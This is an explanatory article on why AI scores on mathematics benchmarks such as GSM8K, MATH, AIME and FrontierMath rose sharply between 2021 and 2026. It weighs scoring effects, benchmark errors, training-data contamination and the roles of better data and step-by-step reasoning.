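# Why AI scores in mathematics jumped, and which other subjects could follow

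## What happened to AI scores in mathematics?

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, to measure how well artificial intelligence (AI) does mathematics and to compare systems with one another and over time. In 2021 the best AI systems solved about 7% of the problems in a well-known set of school competition questions. By September 2026 the best system solved about 98% of a set that professors and postdoctoral researchers had written from their own research. Scores jumped in 2022, around the start of 2025, and again in 2026. They rose more slowly between the jumps, though how slowly is open to argument.

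### Language models, training and answering

Nearly all the systems in this record are language models. A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the model on enormous amounts of text and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters so that the predictions come closer to the real text. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. If it is given a textbook page that ends in an exercise, it will continue with something that looks like a solution.

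Training a large model can take months. Answering questions is a separate stage, during which the model's parameters stay frozen. A user supplies a question, and the model writes its reply token by token. This process runs again for every question and may cost a fraction of a cent or many dollars, depending on how much the model writes before giving its final answer.

Developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of attempt that earned higher rewards more likely.

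A benchmark score is usually the share of problems that a model gets right. If every system scores near zero or near 100%, the scores don't show which systems are better, so a benchmark is informative only in the middle of the range. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score too high for it to separate them. Most of the tests below are saturated, so this section has to follow progress from one test to the next.

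### The tests

The easiest is GSM8K, which OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published in 2021. It holds 8,500 school word problems that each take two to eight steps of arithmetic. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver has to give the total (72). OpenAI paid people to write the problems, and a program checks the model's final number against the stored answer. A small group of children aged nine to twelve got 60% on a sample, and OpenAI's system at the time got 55%. CodeSOTA's *Math benchmarks*, a leaderboard page, now lists eleven models at 98% or above.

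MATH is harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) introduced this set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. One of the easier problems asks how many different groups of two marbles Tom can choose if he has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven, because there are six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows. Answers may be numbers, fractions or short expressions, and a program again checks for a match. For comparison, a few people attempted a sample of the problems. A doctoral student in computer science who did not much like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

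Some of those problems come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and developers also test models separately on each year's new AIME papers. One 2025 problem is to find the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written "17" divides the number written "97". The bases are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes grading easy. Entrants must qualify through an earlier contest, yet they typically solve only about a third of the problems. Each year's two papers have 15 problems each, 30 in total, so a single problem changes a model's score by more than three percentage points.

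The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students, works differently because it requires proofs. The first problem of the first IMO, in 1959, was to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) cannot be simplified for any whole number n. The proof takes one line: three times the denominator minus twice the numerator equals 1, so no number larger than 1 can divide both. Today's contestants face six much harder problems, worth seven points each, and people mark every solution. Fewer than 9% of contestants reach the gold standard, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025). When the evaluation platform MathArena gave the 2025 problems to the leading public models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 13 of the 42 points, below the 19 needed for bronze, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims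 a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. In the same week, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold level.

The most recent part of the record rests on a test called FrontierMath. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, launched it in November 2024, when older tests no longer separated the best models. More than 60 mathematicians worked on it. Almost all the problems are secret, to keep them out of training data. In one problem that the institute has published, the solver must construct a polynomial of degree 19 that satisfies several conditions on the curve it defines, then calculate its value at 19. The answer has 25 digits, which makes it too long to guess.

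In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code, within a limit of a million tokens per problem. It then submits a short program that returns the answer. Only a correct answer earns a point, and there is no credit for a good approach.

*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, describes the four tiers of FrontierMath problems. Tier 1 is roughly at the level of hard undergraduate or olympiad problems, Tier 2 suits graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory questions of early doctoral work. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in mid-2025. To write its problems, professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent some weeks on a small research project in their field and condensed the result into one problem with a checkable answer.

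Human baselines are rougher for FrontierMath than for the school tests. Epoch AI estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and that the hardest take days. In 2025 it held a contest in which teams drawn from about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists had four and a half hours to work on 23 of the easier problems. The average team solved 19% of them, and about 35% were solved by at least one team. The closest thing to a baseline for Tier 4 is the weeks that the problem writers put in.

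OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and can see part of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 secret problems in the original version of the hardest tier, along with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20.

### The record

Leaderboard sites are a poor guide to FrontierMath. All 14 results that LLM Stats listed for it in June 2026 were reported by the models' own developers, so the table below uses Epoch AI's own runs where they exist. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* cover the original version of the test (v1), and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) covers the corrected version (v2). Version 2 replaced version 1 on 12 June 2026, after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. The 2022 MATH figure is from Lewkowycz and colleagues (2022), *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems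 with Language Models*. The 2024 AIME and MATH figures are OpenAI's, mostly from its article *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024).

| Date | System | Test | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | best of several language models | MATH | 6.9% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| June 2022 | Minerva (Google) | MATH | 50.3% | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | MATH, 500-problem sample | 60.3% | OpenAI |
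| May 2024 | GPT-4o | AIME 2024 | 12% | OpenAI |
| September 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | MATH, 500-problem sample | 94.8% | OpenAI |
| September 2024 | o1 | AIME 2024 | 74% | OpenAI |
| November 2024 | leading models | FrontierMath, first problems | under 2% | 量子位 |
| December 2024 | o3 (OpenAI), preview | AIME 2024 | 96.7% | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | o3, preview | FrontierMath, first problems | about 25% | OpenAI |
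| April 2025 | o3, as released | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, v1 | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| July 2025 | best model at launch of the tier | FrontierMath Tier 4, v1 | about 5% | 量子位 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | FrontierMath Tier 4, v1 | 13% | Epoch AI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, v1 | 38% | Epoch AI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | FrontierMath Tier 4, v1 | 19% | Epoch AI |
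| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, v1 | about 41% | Epoch AI |
| early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, v1 | 50% | Epoch AI |
| early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | FrontierMath Tier 4, v1 | 38% | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, v2 | 87% | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FrontierMath Tier 4, v2 | 88% | Epoch AI |
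| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | FrontierMath Tier 4, v2 | 97.6% | 量子位, from OpenAI |

Scores on MATH first rose steeply in June 2022, when Minerva raised the best published result by 43 points from 6.9%, a record that had stood for fifteen months. This was a discontinuity, meaning a gain far larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. Minerva also scored 78.5% on GSM8K, where OpenAI's system had scored 55% the previous autumn.

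Progress slowed over the next two years. GPT-4o, one of the strongest general models of mid-2024, scored only ten points higher on MATH than Minerva had. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because Minerva's score came from a vote among many attempts at each problem. A specialised OpenAI system had already reached 78% in 2023. But no gain in those two years came close to the jump in 2022, and on the harder AIME questions GPT-4o solved fewer than two of 15 on average.

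The next advance was o1, the first prominent reasoning model (a model that has learned, through reinforcement learning, to write out long intermediate steps before it answers), followed three months later by o3. OpenAI's best score on the 2024 AIME papers rose from 12% in May 2024 to 74% with o1 and 96.7% with o3 in December. AIME and MATH were then no longer useful for telling the best models apart. On FrontierMath, every leading model had scored under 2% in November, but the top score reached about 25% by the end of the year.

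Progress in 2025 looks slow or fast depending on which o3 score one starts from. OpenAI's own run gave 25%, but Epoch AI got about 10% when it tested the version released to the public in April 2025. Epoch AI has suggested that OpenAI may have used a stronger set-up, more computing, or an earlier set of 180 problems. Measured from OpenAI's figure, the best score on Tiers 1–3 rose by some 16 points in the following twelve months, a marked slowdown. Measured from Epoch AI's, it rose by about 30 points in eight months. The second comparison is better because one organisation ran both tests on the same problems, although it raised the models' token limit tenfold in November 2025. By that comparison, gains in 2025 were fast and fairly steady.

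FrontierMath v2 replaced v1 in June 2026, and scores on v2 are, in Epoch AI's words, "higher across the board". Part of the jump from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on Tier 4, the hardest tier, to Claude Fable 5's 88% therefore comes from the corrected problems. Comparing scores within each version avoids this effect. Within v1, the best Tier 4 score doubled from 19% to 38% in a few months. Within v2, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from before the summer, scores about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% by September. Together, these gains total more than 40 points on Tier 4 in about ten months, without counting any progress between the two periods. Scores on Tiers 1–3 rose less within v1, from 41% to 50%.

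Individual Tier 4 scores need some caution because the tier is small. The v2 score covers 41 problems, since two of the tier's 43 are public, and each is worth about 2.4 points. 量子位 reports 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and Epoch AI's newsletter reports 88%, a difference of one problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41, or 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

Unlike a single model's score, the 100% figure for Tier 4 is the share of problems that at least one model has solved in at least one attempt. That count was three problems when the tier launched and had reached eight by the autumn of 2025. Epoch AI put it at 20 of 48 after the tests of GPT-5.4 Pro. On 12 September 2026, 量子位 reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved problem and that Epoch AI now called the tier saturated. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked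 for numerical shortcuts, whereas this solution was close to his own.

Epoch AI's successor benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), contains 68 conjectures drawn from the problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, all still unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. In the first round, GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four systems settled none.

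## How much of the jump comes from how scores are counted?

Almost every score in the record above gives credit only for an exactly right final answer. Counting this way can make steady improvement look sudden. It also relies on the stored answers being correct and on the models not having seen the problems in training, and neither has always been true. Some of the rise since 2021 therefore comes from how the models were measured.

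### The dispute over emergent abilities

The argument about sudden gains began with graphs that plotted scores against model size rather than time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their main examples, a test of short additions, subtractions and multiplications, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to zero until the model reached 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply. Similarly, asking a model to write out its steps beat asking for the answer alone only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters.

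Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates the abruptness. Suppose the answer to a sum is five tokens long and a model gets credit only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises evenly with model size, from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. In general, if p is the chance of a correct token and L is the length of the answer, the score is about p^L. The formula assumes that the tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they aren't, but it still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

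Their main test used four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They scored the same outputs in two ways. Under exact matching, scores on the longer answers showed the familiar jump as the models got larger. Under token edit distance, which counts how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right, scores improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions. With the larger set, even the smallest model scored above chance.

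Schaeffer and colleagues had no access to other companies' models, so they used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that earlier researchers had marked as emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. When Schaeffer's team rescored Google's LaMDA models by the probability the models gave to the right option, the leaps disappeared. The team also deliberately produced leaps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a sharp enough measure.

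Wei and colleagues had already considered the lack of partial credit and thought it an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get wrong. Multiple-choice grading also has a threshold, though, because the grade changes from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most likely. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) instead criticize the substitute measures. A model that gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 is one token away from the right answer, 9724, but is off by 7,000. They also object that part of the evidence is plotted on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. The threshold for calling a result emergent was also strict. Four models of increasing size with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5 on a measure where Schaeffer and colleagues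 required 100.

Some experiments still found jumps after dropping all-or-nothing scoring, and these are harder to explain by how scores are counted. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of a small open model with half a billion parameters, reset each copy's last layer at random, and trained the copies further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the copies split into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. When they used a model three times as large, every copy scored around or above the guessing level. So each copy either has the skill or lacks it, and the chance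 of having it rises smoothly with model size.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied models with 14 to 410 million parameters during training. The probability that a model assigned to the correct next token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump came when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Transplanting those attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump recovered most of the gain.

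By contrast, Berti and colleagues report a study by Sun and Wang of more than 5,000 models from a public leaderboard, which found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks, including GSM8K and the hardest level of MATH. The two findings are compatible, because an average over many models can rise smoothly while individual models change suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of research on models' inner workings, similarly concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported leaps but not others, and that nobody can yet say in general which leaps reflect a change inside the model.

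That verdict is fair for models of different sizes, but it doesn't settle why mathematics scores jumped over time. OpenAI changed how it trained its models between GPT-4o and o1, and scores could jump after such a change even if they respond smoothly to size. The arithmetic from Schaeffer and colleagues still applies.

### Fifty correct steps

Suppose a problem needs 50 steps, and one wrong step spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 0.95^50 of such problems, or about 8%. At 99% per step it solves 0.99^50, or about 61%. Cutting errors from five in a hundred steps to one raises the score nearly eightfold.

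The table below shows a model that improves steadily by repeatedly halving its error rate. The last column gives the log-odds of the score, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share solved to the share not solved. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, and moving from 1% to 2% adds as much to the log-odds as moving from 98% to 99%.

| Errors per step | Problems solved | Log-odds of the score |
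|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| 4% | 13% | −1.9 |
| 2% | 36% | −0.6 |
| 1% | 61% | 0.4 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 1.3 |
| 0.25% | 88% | 2.0 |

The model's score in percentages seems flat at first, then shoots up, then levels out. The sudden rise disappears in log-odds, where the score climbs with every halving, fastest at the start and then gradually more slowly. A wrong step does less harm to real models than this calculation assumes, because they can go back and repair it. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone from Epoch AI who had read the long reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini wrote that the model was fairly good at catching its own errors.

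The same conversion to log-odds makes the rise in MATH scores look fairly even, though steepest at the start. The best scores of 2021, 2022, 2023 and September 2024 (6.9%, 50.3%, 78% and 94.8%) become −2.6, 0.0, 1.3 and 2.9. The apparent two-year pause and the leap after it come largely from leaving out OpenAI's specialised system of 2023.

The jump on AIME, by contrast, is still steep when scores are converted to log-odds. GPT-4o scored 12%, o1 74% and o3 96.7%, which convert to −2.0, 1.0 and 3.4. That is a gain of about 5.4 in seven months, roughly what MATH gained in three and a half years. The starting point may be too low, because a specialised system might have beaten GPT-4o on AIME.

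Even where log-odds smooth the curve, the percentage is often the number that matters. Someone who needs a finished calculation or a complete proof can't use one that is only mostly right. At 95% reliability per step, a model gets a 50-step problem fully right about one time in thirteen, and finding the bad step may take as long as doing the work. At 99%, it succeeds about three times in five. A smooth gain in reliability can therefore make a useless tool useful over a short stretch, and the percentages correctly show that change.

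### Errors in the test

Some benchmarks also contain wrong answers. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the stored answer is wrong, so these errors limit how high a score can go. If 40% of a test's stored answers are wrong, a perfect solver scores 60%, and models' progress seems to stall as they approach that figure. Fixing the test then makes scores jump, even though the models haven't changed.

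In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, the total came to 42% of the 350 problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. Errors were about as common in Tiers 1–3 (128 of 300 problems) as in Tier 4 (19 of 50).

These counts allow a rough estimate of what an old score would be on the corrected test. If GPT-5.4 Pro earned no points on the faulty problems and would do as well on the repaired problems as on the sound ones, its 38% on the old Tier 4 would become about 61%, and its 50% on the old Tiers 1–3 would become about 87%. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 and 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3. By this estimate, the repairs account for nearly half of the rise on Tier 4 in the first half of 2026 and all of the rise on Tiers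 1–3.

The estimate probably corrects too much, since some errors would have left the answer unchanged. If only a third of the problems had fatal errors, as the May notice stated, GPT-5.4 Pro's figures become 57% and 75%. Either way, there is still a clear gain on Tier 4. For Tiers 1–3, it is safest to conclude that these numbers can't show how much the models improved in those months.

Scores from the two versions shouldn't be compared directly, as the reference site systems-analysis.ru warns, but it is easy to do so by accident. The 量子位 article on GPT-6 Astra gives about 5% for the best model when Tier 4 opened (old version) and 97.6% for September 2026 (new version). Mixing versions distorts this comparison only slightly, because 5% on the old test corresponds to only about 8% on its sound problems. It distorts scores in the middle of the range, such as GPT-5.4 Pro's, far more.

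Scores also depend on how an organisation runs the test. OpenAI's and Epoch AI's figures differed for the smaller o3-mini as well as for o3. o3-mini scored 11% in Epoch AI's run and at least 25% in OpenAI's announcement. The Epoch AI commenter on LessWrong was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher performance from the model.

### Test problems in the training data

The most common suspicion about high scores is contamination, which means that test problems or close copies of them were in the model's training data. Much of that data comes from the internet, where GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use, and found 27 on which at least one company's models had scored above 80%. They write that it is generally unknown whether skill or contamination contributed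 more to the high scores. Researchers have tried to find out by building tests that a model can't have seen.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K and called the set GSM1k. To check that the two sets matched, they asked annotators to pick the one new problem out of a group with four old ones. Annotators succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. People also solved about as many new problems as old ones under a time limit.

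Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new set. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to lose more accuracy, a sign that they had partly memorised it. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. So contamination inflated some GSM8K scores by a few points, but it can't explain the best systems' rise from 55% to above 95%.

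The evidence for MATH is more mixed. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores between 26% and 71% for four small open models, against about 15% for an older comparison model. A more telling test is to change the problems. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had twelve doctoral students rewrite 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. The simple version changes a detail, often a number, so that the original method still works. The hard version changes as few words as possible but makes the original method fail.

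One original problem asks for the chance that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table were sitting next to one another, which is 1/12. The hard version has the three speak in a set order and asks for the chance that the second speaker sat beside both the others. The answer drops to 1/36, because the second speaker must be the one in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, got this right in half of 20 attempts. In some of the others, it solved the original problem instead and answered 1/12.

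| Model | Original problems | Simple changes | Hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMATH-13B | 21% | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |

MetaMATH-13B, a small open model specialised for mathematics, is an example of memorisation. It solved 32% of the original problems that came from MATH's public training set but only 5% of those from the test set. OpenAI's o1-mini lost no points when the problems were changed in simple ways, but lost 16 points on the hard changes. Some of that loss came from the problems being harder, but Huang and colleagues examined 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% to using a remembered method where it no longer worked.

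The comparison between GPT-4o and o1-mini matters most for the 2024 jump. Compared with GPT-4o, o1-mini scored 27 points higher on the original problems and 39 points higher on the versions with hard changes. Log-odds are the fairer measure here because scores on the original problems were already near the top, and in log-odds the gain on the hard changes was about four-fifths of the gain on the originals. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to problems that did not exist when the benchmark came out.

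Contests held after a model's release offer a cleaner check, because the problems didn't exist when its developers trained it. *MathArena* (Balunovic and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven 2025 contests. It found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, the contest behind the steepest rise in the record, so the top scores there are probably somewhat too high. The best models still did impressively on harder and newer contests. Training gains also show up on new contests. *Seirênes* (2026) reports that a new training method raised one open model's score from 5.3% to 17.8% on the 2026 AIME, held well over a year after that model's release. Both scores are low, which shows how far a small model could lag behind the leaders on new problems.

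The one known exception to FrontierMath's secrecy is that OpenAI has access to part of the test. It has access to all but 50 of the first 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Outsiders can't rule out that this helped OpenAI's models. However, Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Fable 5 set the record on the corrected test in June 2026.

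### What remains of the rise

Most of the rise remains after accounting for how scores are counted, though percentages at the top of the scale are less exact than they look. The 2024 gains remain when the problems are altered. The 2026 gains remain on Tier 4 of FrontierMath after a generous allowance for corrections to the problems, but they can't be measured on Tiers 1–3 until someone runs the older models on the corrected problems.

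Unsolved problems are another kind of check, because they have no stored answers that a model could have memorised or that could be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had put to a model, or about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were full solutions and 42% came with complete proofs in Lean.

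Contamination is still possible in a weaker sense, because part of a solution may already be published. Adamczewski and Bloom call this the one weakness that a controlled test on open problems does not remove. They add that it can be hard to distinguish reproducing known work from recombining it into new mathematics. Their test does fix the problems and the budget in advance, so GPT-6 Astra's failures are counted along with its two successes.

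## What did better data and step-by-step reasoning add?

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported scores of 5.4% for a model with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% for one fifteen times larger. On that trend, each tenfold increase in size adds about 1.3 percentage points, so reaching 40% would take about 10^35 parameters. The largest model tested had fewer than 10^12. Hendrycks and colleagues did not expect bigger models to solve MATH and concluded that progress would need new algorithms. Minerva passed 40% fifteen months later with 5.4 × 10^11 parameters.

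Experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues had already suggested that better training data could raise scores where larger models had not. They wrote 100 scripts that generated about five million exercises, and added 100,000 problems from the teaching site Khan Academy. A model with 0.1 billion parameters that first trained on this collection scored 5.4% on MATH, about the same as the 5.2% scored by a version of GPT-3 that was 130 times larger but had not trained on it.

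Their other idea, having the model write out a solution before its answer, lowered their best model's score from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that an early mistake in a solution made the later steps go wrong too.

### Worked steps in the prompt

Researchers test a base model by putting a few solved examples before the question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared examples that give only the answer with examples that also show the steps. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the example gave only the answer, 11, the model replied 27. When the example also showed that two cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct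 answer.

Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and changed nothing inside the models. These are some of their scores on GSM8K, the set of school word problems:

| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with worked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
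| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The largest PaLM model beat the 55% scored the previous autumn by an OpenAI system trained specially for these problems. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning grew with model size, but size wasn't the only factor, since PaLM with 62 billion parameters gained far more than the larger LaMDA.

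Worked steps help because a model does a fixed amount of computing for each token it writes. If it has to give the number of apples immediately, it must do the subtraction and the addition together, without writing down the 3. Once it has written "3", it can use that number to predict the next token. Each prediction is also easier, because what follows "3 + 6 =" is more obvious than the answer to the original question. A longer problem gets more steps and therefore more computing.

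More computation alone isn't enough, though. When Wei and colleagues had the models write a row of dots as long as the necessary equation, scores were about the same as without reasoning steps. Scores were also about the same when the models wrote their reasoning after the answer, so the worked examples must have done more than help the models recall relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation helped on one- and two-step problems but hardly at all on GSM8K, where the hard part is turning the story into an equation.

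Writing out steps can also lower accuracy, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. That would explain why small models lost accuracy, and why Hendrycks and colleagues saw a drop in 2021 with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical solutions, and that larger models made fewer of these errors. Asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, PaLM with 62 billion parameters multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the 540-billion version converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8.

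People soon found that they could often leave out the worked examples. The researcher Nathan Lambert recalls in his course slides, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question had roughly the same effect as including them.

### Minerva: the same model with more mathematics to read

Worked steps alone did little for MATH, on which the largest PaLM model scored only 8.8% even with four worked solutions in the prompt. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes Minerva, which is the same model after further training on 38.5 billion tokens of technical text. Of these, 21 billion came from scientific papers on the preprint server arXiv and 17.5 billion from web pages containing mathematics. The training task was still to predict the next token.

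Much of the work went into keeping the formulas intact. Many web pages store formulas as typesetting code inside hidden tags, so a program that strips out the tags and their contents also deletes the formulas. Lewkowycz and colleagues selected pages by their mathematical markup and extracted the code, so that the model read formulas such as e^(πi) + 1 = 0 in full. About 80% of the pages had formulas they could recover this way. They also cut the papers from two million to 1.2 million by removing those that were very long, badly structured or empty after cleaning.

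They trained three sizes of PaLM on this text, so the effects of data and size can be compared. The last column shows scores for the most common answer from many attempts at each problem.

| Parameters | PaLM, one attempt | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

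The smallest Minerva outscored the largest PaLM with about one sixtieth of the parameters. Size also helped more after training on better data. Going from 8 to 540 billion parameters added 7 points to PaLM's score and almost 20 to Minerva's. The benefit of size may be even larger than this, because the largest Minerva trained on only 26 billion tokens of that data, against 164 billion for the smallest.

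Of the 43 points between the old record of 6.9% and Minerva's 50.3%, about 25 came from the technical text, 17 from voting and 2 from starting with a stronger model, PaLM. But the old record understated what existing models could do by then. OpenAI's davinci-002, which was already on sale, scored 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues ran it with the same worked examples. Ability therefore rose by less than the published scores, though the gain was still large.

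On GSM8K, by contrast, most of the gain came from worked steps, which raised the largest PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. The technical text added only about two more points. School word problems use everyday language and easy arithmetic, and PaLM had probably already seen enough of both in training. Competition problems need notation, identities and standard methods that are rarer in ordinary text.

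Training on the benchmark's own problems helped much less than this reading. MATH comes with 7,500 training problems and solutions, and further training on them raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM from 1.5% to at most 5.6%. It did not help Minerva. Lewkowycz and colleagues also searched Minerva's web text for 100 of the problems it had solved most confidently and found none of them. When people checked the correct answers from the 62-billion-parameter version, they judged about 8% to have a faulty or incomplete solution, and about 30% on the hardest problems.

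### Mining, generating and selecting data

Minerva's largest version was far too big for most researchers to run. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model with 7 billion parameters could match it. The researchers, at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, used data from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

DeepSeekMath started with an existing collection of mathematical web pages and used it to train a simple classifier. The researchers ran the classifier on a web archive and kept the top-ranked pages. For each website where it had picked out more than 10% of the pages, they marked the mathematical parts by hand, added the missed pages to the examples and retrained the classifier. They stopped after the fourth round, when 98% of what it found was already in the collection. The result was 120 billion tokens, nearly seven times the web text Minerva had. They also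 removed any passage that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a benchmark problem.

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.2% on MATH with one attempt per problem, against 33.6% for the largest Minerva. Some of the gain comes from a longer training run and from starting with a model already trained on computer code. A cleaner comparison uses a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained for the same number of tokens on each of several collections. It scored 3.0% on MATH without mathematical training, 8.9% with an earlier set of web pages and 13.6% with the new one.

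One collection of mostly scientific papers gave only 3.3%. Shao and colleagues found more generally that papers did not notably improve results on their benchmarks. Half of Minerva's training mixture was papers, so the web pages, with their exercises and explanations, probably produced most of its improvement. But the tests all used school and undergraduate problems, and papers may matter more for research mathematics.

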